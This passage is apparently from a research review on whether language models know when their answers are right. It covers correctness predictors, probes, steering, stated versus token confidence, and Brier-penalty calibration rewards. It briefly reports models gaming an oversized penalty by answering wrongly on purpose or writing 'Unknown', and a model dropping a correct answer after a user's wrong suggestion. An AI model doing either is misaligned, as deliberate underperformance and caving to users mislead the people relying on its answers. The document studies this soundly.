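Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict whether they could answer each question. They then looked at cases where one model predicted yes and another predicted no. If these predictions reflect each model's own strengths, the model that predicted yes should do better.

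Differences in confidence between models rarely predicted differences in their performance. On general-knowledge questions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.037, and it disappeared among models with similar accuracy. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but there the reasoning models often solved the problem before giving a confidence estimate.

Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own judgements, repeated 20 times, with the consensus, meaning the share of all the models that said yes. On the general-knowledge questions, the AUROC for Claude 3 Haiku's correctness was 0.622 for its own judgements and 0.750 for the consensus. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.731 and 0.751. The consensus benefits from averaging over different models, some stronger than the one it predicts, so its higher AUROC doesn't by itself show that a model lacks private information. The comparison of pairs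 is better evidence, although a single yes or no is a coarse measure of confidence and could miss small differences.

### One predictor for eight models

If a model has little private information about its own correctness, a developer can train one outside predictor for many models. Xiao and colleagues trained such a predictor, which they call a generalized correctness model, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the graded responses of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Its AUROC for Llama3-70B's responses was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama3-70B's own P(True).

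That comparison is between a trained predictor and an untrained one. Other results in the paper show how much of the difference comes from training:

| Predictor of Llama3-70B's correctness | Graded responses used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, P(True) | none | 0.584 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B's | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama3-70B's | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-8B | all eight models' | 0.849 |
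| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B's | 0.875 |

Training Llama on its own graded responses closes more than three-quarters of the gap. But a model with 8 billion parameters does slightly better than Llama when trained on the same data, and clearly better when trained on data from eight models. A large model other than Llama, trained only on Llama's responses, does better still.

Training a general predictor on eight models instead of one raised the AUROC for all eight, by an average of 0.041. Part of this gain comes from longer training, because the general predictor saw eight times as many examples. When the researchers trained both kinds of predictor for Llama3.1-8B until they began to overfit, the general predictor's advantage fell from 0.033 to 0.018.

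The general predictor also worked on models that were not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.876 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.643 for Phi's own P(True), and 0.877 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.861 for Qwen's own P(True). An outside predictor therefore adds much less when the model's own untrained P(True) is already good, and Llama3-70B's 0.584 was a low baseline.

### What the predictor learns from the question and the answer

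Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the predictor's input to find out what it relies on. The table gives the AUROCs for predicting Llama3.1-8B's correctness on MMLU.

| Input | Trained on Llama3.1-8B only | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A predictor given only the question can learn which kinds of question the model tends to get right. This accounts for most of the improvement over chance. Adding the model's answer letter lets the predictor compare that answer with its own knowledge, and raises the AUROC by about 0.07.

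Giving the predictor the full response adds another 0.04 to 0.05. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But the response also contains the model's explanation, which for mathematics questions sometimes includes more than a thousand tokens of working. The predictor could be finding errors in that reasoning, so the gain may not come from phrasing alone.

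They also argue that training on several models especially helps with checking answers against stored knowledge, because adding the letter raised accuracy by 7 points for the general predictor and 4 points for the specific one. The AUROCs don't support this, since they rose by nearly the same amount, 0.071 for the general predictor and 0.075 for the specific one.

When the general predictor saw the question and the answer letter, removing the answering model's name from the prompt lowered its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor therefore seems to rank answers mostly by how hard the question is for models in general and whether the answer looks right, and only slightly by the particular model's strengths.

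### Retrieving a track record

As an alternative to fine-tuning the predictor on a model's history, Xiao and colleagues stored the model's graded responses in a searchable collection. For each new response, they retrieved the five most similar past examples and put them in the predictor's prompt with their grades. The predictor then wrote a short analysis and a probability that the new response was correct.

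The retrieved text here is evidence about the model's past performance, not about the facts in the question. If the new question is about who won the Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the examples might show that the model got three of five similar questions about engineering prizes wrong, but they wouldn't normally include the winner's name.

The table gives the AUROCs with and without the five examples. The paper doesn't label the smaller predictor in its TriviaQA results, but it appears to be Qwen3-8B, as on MMLU.

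| Predictor | Target | MMLU, without | MMLU, with | TriviaQA, without | TriviaQA, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | 0.805 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-27B | 0.738 | 0.726 | 0.687 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-32B | Llama3.1-8B | 0.833 | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-32B | Gemma3-27B | 0.725 | 0.796 | 0.747 | 0.785 |

On MMLU, the examples helped the larger predictor and slightly hurt the smaller one. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a predictor needs a minimum level of ability to benefit. But the smaller predictor improved for both targets on TriviaQA, which suggests otherwise. MMLU responses are nearly three times as long on average as TriviaQA responses, so five of them may have been too much text for the smaller model to use well.

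Even with the examples, the larger predictor did worse on MMLU than the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had AUROCs of 0.890 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.865 for Gemma3-27B. The larger predictor also took about 20 times as long, at 2.6 seconds per response compared with 0.125.

### New questions and selective answering

Xiao and colleagues tested their general predictor, trained on MMLU, on Llama3.1-8B's responses to TriviaQA. It had an AUROC of 0.896, essentially the same as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself (0.895). Nguyen's classifier, which used question embeddings, fell almost to chance when it was trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on TriviaQA. Xiao and colleagues' predictor probably transferred better because it could check the response against knowledge stored in its weights, which it can do on any dataset. Even without training, a P(True) baseline had an AUROC of 0.839.

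The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. The ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Fitting a smooth correction curve on 5 percent of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 graded responses, lowered the ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC unchanged.

The researchers tested whether the scores are useful in practice by using them for selective answering, where the system gives an answer only if the answer's score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold usually raises both coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the error rate).

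At a risk of 5 percent, the general predictor allowed 30.0 percent more coverage for Llama3-70B than the model's own P(True) and 10.8 percent more than a Qwen3-8B predictor trained only on Llama3-70B's responses. Llama3-70B answers 78.3 percent of the questions correctly, so even a perfect predictor could cover only about 82 percent of the questions at this risk (0.783/0.95).

The gain of 10.8 percent is more informative because both predictors were trained. The comparison doesn't include Llama trained to predict its own correctness, so it doesn't show how much coverage comes from using a different model. A developer would also have to choose the threshold before knowing which answers are wrong. Well-calibrated scores make that easier, and the TriviaQA result suggests recalibrating them whenever the questions change.

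### Self-prediction on other tasks

Models can sometimes predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own outputs, such as the second character of a response. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 percent.

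This doesn't conflict with Xiao and colleagues' results. If Llama would answer "Sugeno", it can in principle work out that answer internally and report that its second letter is "u", but doing so doesn't tell it whether Sugeno really won. Binder and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that correctness depends on an objective truth that the model can't access directly. They describe the results of Kadavath and colleagues' earlier swap test on correctness as mixed but generally positive.

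Later studies of behaviour have had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict themselves and each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) also found no advantage for models judging the sampling temperature used to generate their own text.

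Researchers also dispute what a self-advantage would mean. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that models predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. A self-advantage might then require no special ability to inspect internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that in some tests where models seemed to report on their hidden states, a classifier that saw only the input did as well.

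### Whether fine-tuning can miss what activations hold

The swap test by Xiao and colleagues measures what a fine-tuned model can output as a "yes" or "no", which may be less information than its activations contain. When Llama processes its response in a grading prompt, its activations are not exactly the same as when it generated the response. The fine-tuning also trained only a small number of added weights, in a single pass through the data. A probe is a more direct test because it takes the activations as input.

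In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the swap test by training probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using the hidden states of either that model or another model that had read the same question. The main tests covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states were in most cases no better for predicting its correctness than those of the best other model, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' results.

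However, the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions. On these questions, a probe can predict whether one model is correct from the other model's hidden states just by detecting whether that other model is correct. Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states now gave the better prediction in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they had no advantage in mathematics.

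The advantage of a model's own hidden states over an outsider's is small. In a later comparison that added a 32-billion-parameter outsider, it was 0.03 to 0.08 in AUROC for the three smaller models at their best layers. Ashuach and colleagues also report each advantage as a share of the gap between the outsider's AUROC and 1. Together, these figures imply AUROCs of roughly 0.53 to 0.59 for a model's own hidden states and 0.48 to 0.55 for the best outsider's. Even the better predictions are therefore not far above chance on these questions.

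The method may also exaggerate the advantage, because on these questions the target is wrong whenever the outsider is right. If a probe has learned to treat signs that the outsider is correct as evidence that the target is too, those signs will make its predictions worse here. But this can happen only if the outsider's hidden states contain information about its own correctness, so the objection casts doubt on the size of the advantage more than on its existence.

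That private information may reflect the model's opinion of its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and film questions. After each answer, the model judged whether its answer was correct. Lu then looked at cases where the model confidently rejected a correct answer or confidently endorsed a wrong one.

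Lu trained probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other, using answers for which correctness and the model's own judgement conflicted. A probe that detects correctness should score the correct answers higher, but in all eight tests the probes tended to give higher scores to the wrong answers the model had endorsed. Because Lu selected conflicting cases, the result doesn't show how often probes fail on ordinary answers, where correctness and self-judgement usually agree. It suggests a reason why another model can be better at catching a model's confident mistakes.

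## Experiments on what a stated confidence reflects

Stated confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability does, partly because many models give nearly every answer the same high number. Kim and Kang's results suggest that the ratings may also follow how committed a model is to its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that stated confidence predicts what a model will do with its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, though the reason is less clear.

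### Committing to an answer or withholding it

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran, the lead author of the four-phase abstention study, first had each model answer a question. In a second call, the model saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be right, using either one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. In a third call, it saw the question and answer again and chose whether to show the answer to a user (commit) or abstain. The rating prompt didn't mention abstention, so the model couldn't adjust its rating to fit the later choice.

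Without reasoning first, four models answered up to 2,000 multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA and 500 science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, temperature-scaled token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence ratings given as phrases. The table gives cross-validated AUROCs, which differ slightly.

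| Model and dataset | Stated: correctness | Stated: abstention | Token: correctness | Token: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
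| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

For abstention, the AUROC is the chance that an answer the model commits to has a higher score than one it withholds. Kumaran calls the difference between the two AUROCs the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The gap was positive for ratings given as phrases in all eight combinations, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26. For token probability, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and was above 0.05 only for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Numerical ratings had gaps of up to 0.25, although the two Gemma models' ratings predicted neither outcome on MMLU-Pro.

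The wording of the abstention prompt doesn't explain the gap. The main prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72 to 35 percent, but the median gap for ratings given as phrases was still 0.16.

The gap is the difference between how well a signal predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness, so a signal can have a large gap just because it predicts correctness badly. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, token probability predicted both outcomes better than confidence ratings given in phrases, but the ratings had the larger gap. The table therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is always the better predictor of abstention.

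### Why a gap alone proves little

A gap can also appear when confidence contains only information about correctness. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 are right, and another 100 a confidence of 0.4, of which 40 are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6, confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is only 0.71, because some high-confidence answers are wrong and some low-confidence ones are right. This gap of 0.29 is larger than any in the table.

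Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to solve it by removing from stated confidence whatever it shares with token probability. For each model and dataset, he fits a straight line:

$$\text{stated}=\alpha+\beta\cdot\text{token}+\text{residual}$$

He treats token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence that its answer is right. He argues that if a rating is just that evidence plus noise, the residual should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the rating also contains a separate tendency to stand by the answer, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

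The results look like the second case. The residual's median AUROC was 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. When he instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the median AUROC was 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness. The two residuals therefore predicted abstention about equally well, but only the token-probability residual also predicted correctness.

This is good evidence that the ratings add little information about correctness beyond token probability. The ratings also added little in a regression that predicted correctness from token probability and both kinds of rating. Token probability alone accounted for 42 to 87 percent of what the three signals together explained, and the ratings' unique share was usually about 2 percent.

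The residuals are weaker evidence for a separate tendency to commit. In both of Kumaran's accounts, the model abstains when its stated confidence, including noise, falls below a threshold. Noise that lowers the rating therefore makes abstention more likely, so the noise in the first account would also predict abstention, unless it entered when the model wrote its rating and had no effect on the later decision. The test can rule out noise that affects only the rating, but it can't distinguish a tendency to commit from a mistaken estimate of correctness that the model makes both when it rates the answer and when it decides whether to abstain.

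Kumaran also notes that the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 in several combinations, as low as 0.40, meaning that answers with lower residuals were right more often. He sees this as evidence against the first account, but a coarse rating scale could produce the same result. The clearest example is Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, 98.6 percent of which were 100. Subtracting a rising line from a nearly constant rating leaves a residual that ranks answers in the reverse order of their token probabilities. The residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, almost exactly one minus token probability's AUROC of 0.79. Ratings in ten phrases should show a milder version of this effect. But the effect would also lower the residual's AUROC for abstention, so it can't explain why the residual predicts abstention.

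The subtraction weakened the rating's link to abstention more in some models than in others. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the AUROC of ratings given as phrases fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. For GPT-4o it fell from 0.71 to 0.54, so most of the information those ratings carried about abstention was also in token probability.

### Models that reason first

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in reasoning mode, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B. They answered questions from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and the hard tier of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Each model received its chain of thought again when it rated its answer and when it decided whether to commit.

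Confidence ratings given in phrases predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median gap in AUROC of 0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, with a gap of −0.08. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-oss-120B's ratings had an AUROC of 0.96 for abstention and 0.77 for correctness. The later decision whether to abstain also explained more of the variation in the ratings than correctness did in 13 of the 16 combinations. Some of these estimates are rough because the models rarely abstained. For example, Kimi K2 Think withheld fewer than 4 percent of its roughly 500 MMLU-Pro answers.

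Stated confidence didn't generally rank answers worse than token probability here. After a long chain of thought, the probability of the answer token is usually close to 1, so Kumaran cut most of the reasoning traces at 95 percent of their length and had the model give its current answer to get a more useful probability. Stated confidence had a higher AUROC for correctness than token probability in four of the seven combinations where he could do this.

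This also makes the residual test less informative. After Kumaran removed correctness and token probability from the ratings, the residual typically kept 87 percent of the ratings' ability to predict abstention. But if token probability no longer captures the model's evidence, removing it leaves most of that evidence in the residual.

### Where the rating comes from

These experiments compare the model's outputs, while *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the network to find out when a model works out its rating. The model might evaluate its answer only when the prompt requests a rating, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve the result later.

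The experiments mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a newline, the instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon after which the model wrote its rating. In this kind of network, a token can't use information from later tokens, so the activations at the newline can't depend on the request for a rating. If changing those activations changes the rating in the expected direction, the model must already have stored something about its confidence there.

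The researchers tried four interventions on the newline:

| Intervention | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Add a direction taken from high- or low-confidence answers | Rose or fell accordingly, most at layers 21 to 25 |
| Replace the answer with average activations, then restore the newline's original ones | Recovered part of the lost confidence, most at layer 25 |
| Replace the newline's activations with an average | Partly disrupted |
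| Insert the newline's activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one | Fell, most at layer 26 |

The same interventions had no comparable effect on the token just after the newline. At the final colon, they worked mostly in later layers, from about layer 30. The last intervention is the most convincing because it changes only the stored activations and keeps the question and answer the same. Swapping activations between two high-confidence answers didn't lower the rating in the same way, so the effect wasn't just disruption from inserting another answer's activations.

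The next experiment blocked the flow of information between tokens, using a shorter prompt that requested a single digit. Blocking the flow from the newline to the colon changed the rating in up to 21 percent of cases. Blocking the direct flow from the question and answer to the colon changed it in about 10 percent, no more than in a control test. Blocking the flow from the answer to the newline changed about 20 percent of ratings, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

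The results count against two simple explanations of the rating: that the model judges the question and answer afresh when the rating is requested, and that it just reports its token probabilities. Interventions at the last token before the answer, where the model produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating. Six measures of token probability together explained 10 percent of the variance in the ratings, while activations at the newline explained 38 percent.

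Kumaran and colleagues reasonably describe this as the main route rather than the only one, since blocking the path from newline to colon left most ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, blocking it had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the more than one hundred tokens in between. They found similar signs that the information is stored after the answer in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

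Finding where a model stores its judgement doesn't reveal what the judgement is about. The paper suggests that it evaluates how well the answer fits the question, not just how fluently the model wrote it. But whatever else the rating contained didn't make it better than token probability at identifying right answers, since its AUROC for correctness was 0.71 and token probability's was 0.75.

### When a model rejects its own answer

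Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the same stored signal helps a model detect its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence. It was then shown each answer again, judged whether that answer was correct, and gave a second answer. It accepted 98 percent of its right answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first attempt to 79.2 percent on the second.

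Stated confidence and token probability predicted the correctness of the first answer about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. They differed much more in predicting the model's verdict on its own answer. Token probability alone had an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers, token probability was no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject (0.48), while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74.

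This repeats the pattern from the commitment experiment, except that the second judgement is explicitly about correctness. A rating can therefore match a model's later behaviour because both reflect the same opinion of the answer. That opinion helps somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones, since the model rejected about a third of its mistakes and very few of its right answers.

The researchers' data support the conclusion that the model's verdict depends on more than token probability, but not their stronger claim that token probability can't be used to detect errors. They argue that a model that always picks the most probable token has by definition given its own answer the highest probability. That probability can still be only 0.3, which is a reason to doubt the answer, and the AUROC of 0.76 shows that low token probabilities do point to errors.

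Activations at the newline also affected the model's verdicts. Kumaran and colleagues measured how well those verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones using d′, which is 0 when they don't separate them at all. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the original activations at the newline raised it to 0.89. But replacing the newline's activations alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer contains much of the same information. At some layers, replacing both lowered d′ more than replacing the last answer token alone.

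The newline also contained some information that the model's output didn't include. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. The model's stated confidence and the strength of its verdict didn't predict which changes would succeed, but a probe on the newline predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### What steering can establish

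In the June study, Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model saw the abstention prompt. One predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, respectively.

This difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The model makes the later decision itself, from nearly the same text, so its activations can contain almost everything that determines the decision. Whether the answer is right also depends on facts the model may not have learned. A probe would therefore predict the decision much better than it predicted correctness even if the activations held only an imperfect estimate of correctness.

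Kumaran also notes that the two probes' directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. That isn't surprising for Gemma 4 either, because on SimpleQA it withheld 14 percent of its right answers and 17 percent of its wrong ones. Whether it withheld an answer was therefore only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

To test for a causal effect, he used steering, as in the earlier work on Gemma 3. He averaged the activations for the 100 answers with the highest ratings, subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest, and did the same for token probability. The two resulting vectors overlapped, with cosines between 0.35 and 0.48 in the relevant layers. He therefore subtracted from the first vector the part that pointed along the second:

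$$w_{\text{stated only}}=w_{\text{stated}}-(w_{\text{stated}}\cdot\hat w_{\text{token}})\,\hat w_{\text{token}}$$

Here $\hat w_{\text{token}}$ is the token-probability vector scaled to length 1. The remaining vector kept 77 to 88 percent of the original's squared length. Kumaran scaled this remaining vector to 12 percent of the size of the activations at the last token of the abstention prompt, and added it there, just before the model chose. On 200 new questions, steering towards low confidence increased abstention more than steering towards high confidence reduced it, probably because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15 percent of SimpleQA questions without steering. The vector specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

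The experiment shows that a direction related to stated confidence, and separate from the one for token probability, can influence the decision. A probe can't show this, because it can pick up information that the model never uses. Kumaran ran this test only in Gemma 4 because the two directions were too similar in Gemma 3 (cosine of about 0.80).

Steering can't show that the direction represents the probability of being right. Abstention would change in the same way if the vector made the model more cautious in general, or if it favoured the letter B, which stood for abstaining. A change in behaviour also doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction this way, because adding the vector may produce activations that rarely occur together. In the earlier abstention study, steering changed how often Gemma answered far more than it changed the accuracy of its answers.

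A direction represents the probability of being right only if answers further along it are right more often, on new subjects as well as familiar ones. This must also hold in cases like those Lu selected, where correctness and the model's own judgement conflict. Combining that evidence with steering would show both what the direction tracks and how it affects the model's output.

### What happens when the user replies

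The experiments so far used one answer per question, with no reply from a user. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured four confidence signals before and after a follow-up message. The signals were stated confidence, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, P(True), and a probe trained on the first answers and not retrained afterward. The main test used Qwen2.5-7B on 200 TriviaQA questions. In the follow-up, the user asked for the answer again, agreed with the model, or challenged it with either a plausible wrong answer or the right one.

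| Follow-up | Change in accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Gives the right answer | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell after every kind of message, even when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose by 25 points. It seems to have depended more on the conversation continuing than on the evidence in it. Token probability rose when the user simply asked again, perhaps because the model can easily repeat an answer already in the conversation.

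P(True), by contrast, fell by 0.85 on average when the model gave up a right answer after the user suggested a wrong one. The model switched to a wrong answer but gave it a low probability of being true. A model can therefore give an answer that it judges unlikely to be true, which matters for any attempt to treat confidence as a measure of commitment to an answer.

How well the signals predicted correctness also changed after the user suggested a wrong answer. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73, while those of token probability and the probe fell from about 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.65. P(True) stayed about the same, at 0.86. If a study measured only one of these signals, its conclusion about the model's confidence would depend on which one it chose.

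Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model keeps its answer, because the probe's score rose on answers that were wrong both times. On questions the probe hadn't been trained on, the average rise was 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B. A smaller rise in Llama-3-8B supports the result, but the result didn't hold up in the other four models. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed the steady fall in stated confidence. The signals also disagree in the other models, but not in exactly the same pattern.

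Qwen2.5-7B's decisions to abstain were still somewhat related to whether its answers were correct. When a later message let it abstain, it did so on 94 percent of the questions it had answered incorrectly twice and 62 percent of those it had answered correctly twice. The probe's score had risen on nearly all of the questions it had answered incorrectly.

Two measures could respond differently to the same message and still both estimate a single underlying confidence if each had its own bias, though Tran argues that they can't. For example, stated confidence might drift down as a conversation gets longer while token probability drifts up through repetition, even if both depend partly on the same judgement. Tran's results do show that researchers can't treat the signals as interchangeable, but they are correlational because Tran didn't intervene on the activations.

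### Stated confidence as a noisy estimate of correctness

The main alternative to Kumaran's reading is that stated confidence is an estimate, though a poor one, of the chance that the answer is right. On this view, the model reports an internal estimate on a coarse scale and uses much the same estimate to decide whether to commit to the answer, so an error in the estimate affects both the rating and the decision.

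This reading can explain most of the findings. It predicts a decision–truth gap because the opinion directly determines the decision but only sometimes matches the truth. It also predicts that the residual from token probability will be related to abstention if the rating and the decision share their errors, which they probably do, since the model forms both after reading the same question and answer. An estimate of correctness could also form at the newline, and steering it down should make a model abstain more. The error-detection results fit especially well because the rating there predicted a verdict on correctness, not a decision about a user.

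Noise can't explain the results if it is independent each time the model judges an answer, because a random error in the rating wouldn't predict a decision in a later call. The noise has to be a stable mistake about the particular answer, which makes the two readings similar. Kumaran writes that an estimate needn't be accurate to count as confidence, and that the ratings still contain some information about correctness. He claims that they are organised more around the later decision than around correctness.

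In some models, stated confidence predicts neither whether an answer is correct nor whether the model will commit to one, because the ratings stay near the top of the scale. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often declined to answer questions even after stating high confidence.

An experiment could separate the two readings by varying the penalty for wrong answers. A larger penalty should make a model less likely to commit to an answer, but it doesn't change the chance that an answer already given is right. If stated confidence fell as the penalty rose, that would favour the commitment reading. If it stayed the same while the model abstained more often, it would look more like an estimate of correctness, though possibly an inaccurate one.

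## Training objectives and attempts to improve stated confidence

Training a model to state more accurate confidence usually improves its calibration a lot and its discrimination somewhat less. The trained models are less well calibrated on new kinds of question than on the kind they trained on. In every experiment below except one on retrieval, confidence predicts whether an answer is correct.

### What the reward encourages

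Reasoning models are usually trained with reinforcement learning. The model tries each question several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is the probability that the answer is correct, whatever confidence the model states. Always stating 100 percent gets the same reward as stating the true probability, so this reward doesn't train the model to state calibrated confidence.

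Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². The expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second form comes from multiplying out the brackets. It is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*².

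Suppose a model's answer "Sugeno" has a 60 percent chance of being right. The model scores 0.36 on average if it states a confidence of 0.6, and 0.27 if it states 0.9. If the alternative answer "Tanaka" has a 30 percent chance, it can score at most 0.09 on average. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

This result fixes the incentive, but it can't give the model information it lacks. Suppose a model answers two equally common kinds of question, getting 90 percent of one kind and 30 percent of the other right, but can't tell them apart. Its best option is to state 0.6 every time, which gives perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Learning to distinguish the two kinds would raise its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.45, so the reward does encourage discrimination. The proof also doesn't show that training will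 find the best policy, or what confidence the model will state on subjects it never trained on.

### How large the penalty can be

If the Brier penalty is too large compared with the reward for a correct answer, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a weight of *k* on the penalty, a model that states its true probability of being correct, *p*, has an expected reward of *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). At *k* = 2 this is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and one half. On such questions, the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0.

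*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that the penalty is safe for weights up to 1 and also tests larger weights. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on a version of HotpotQA with some source passages removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
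| Correctness minus Brier penalty, weight 1 | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty, weight 2 | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With a weight of 2, accuracy fell by 16 percent on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. Some models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of trying to answer. But the same reward barely changed accuracy on one set of maths problems and reduced it to almost zero on another, so the formula doesn't predict when a model will learn to respond this way.

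The paper also compares several rewards that all have their optimum at *q* = *p* but differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. In most tests, models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence less ended up more overconfident. If training had reached the optimum, all of these models would have stated their true chances of being correct.

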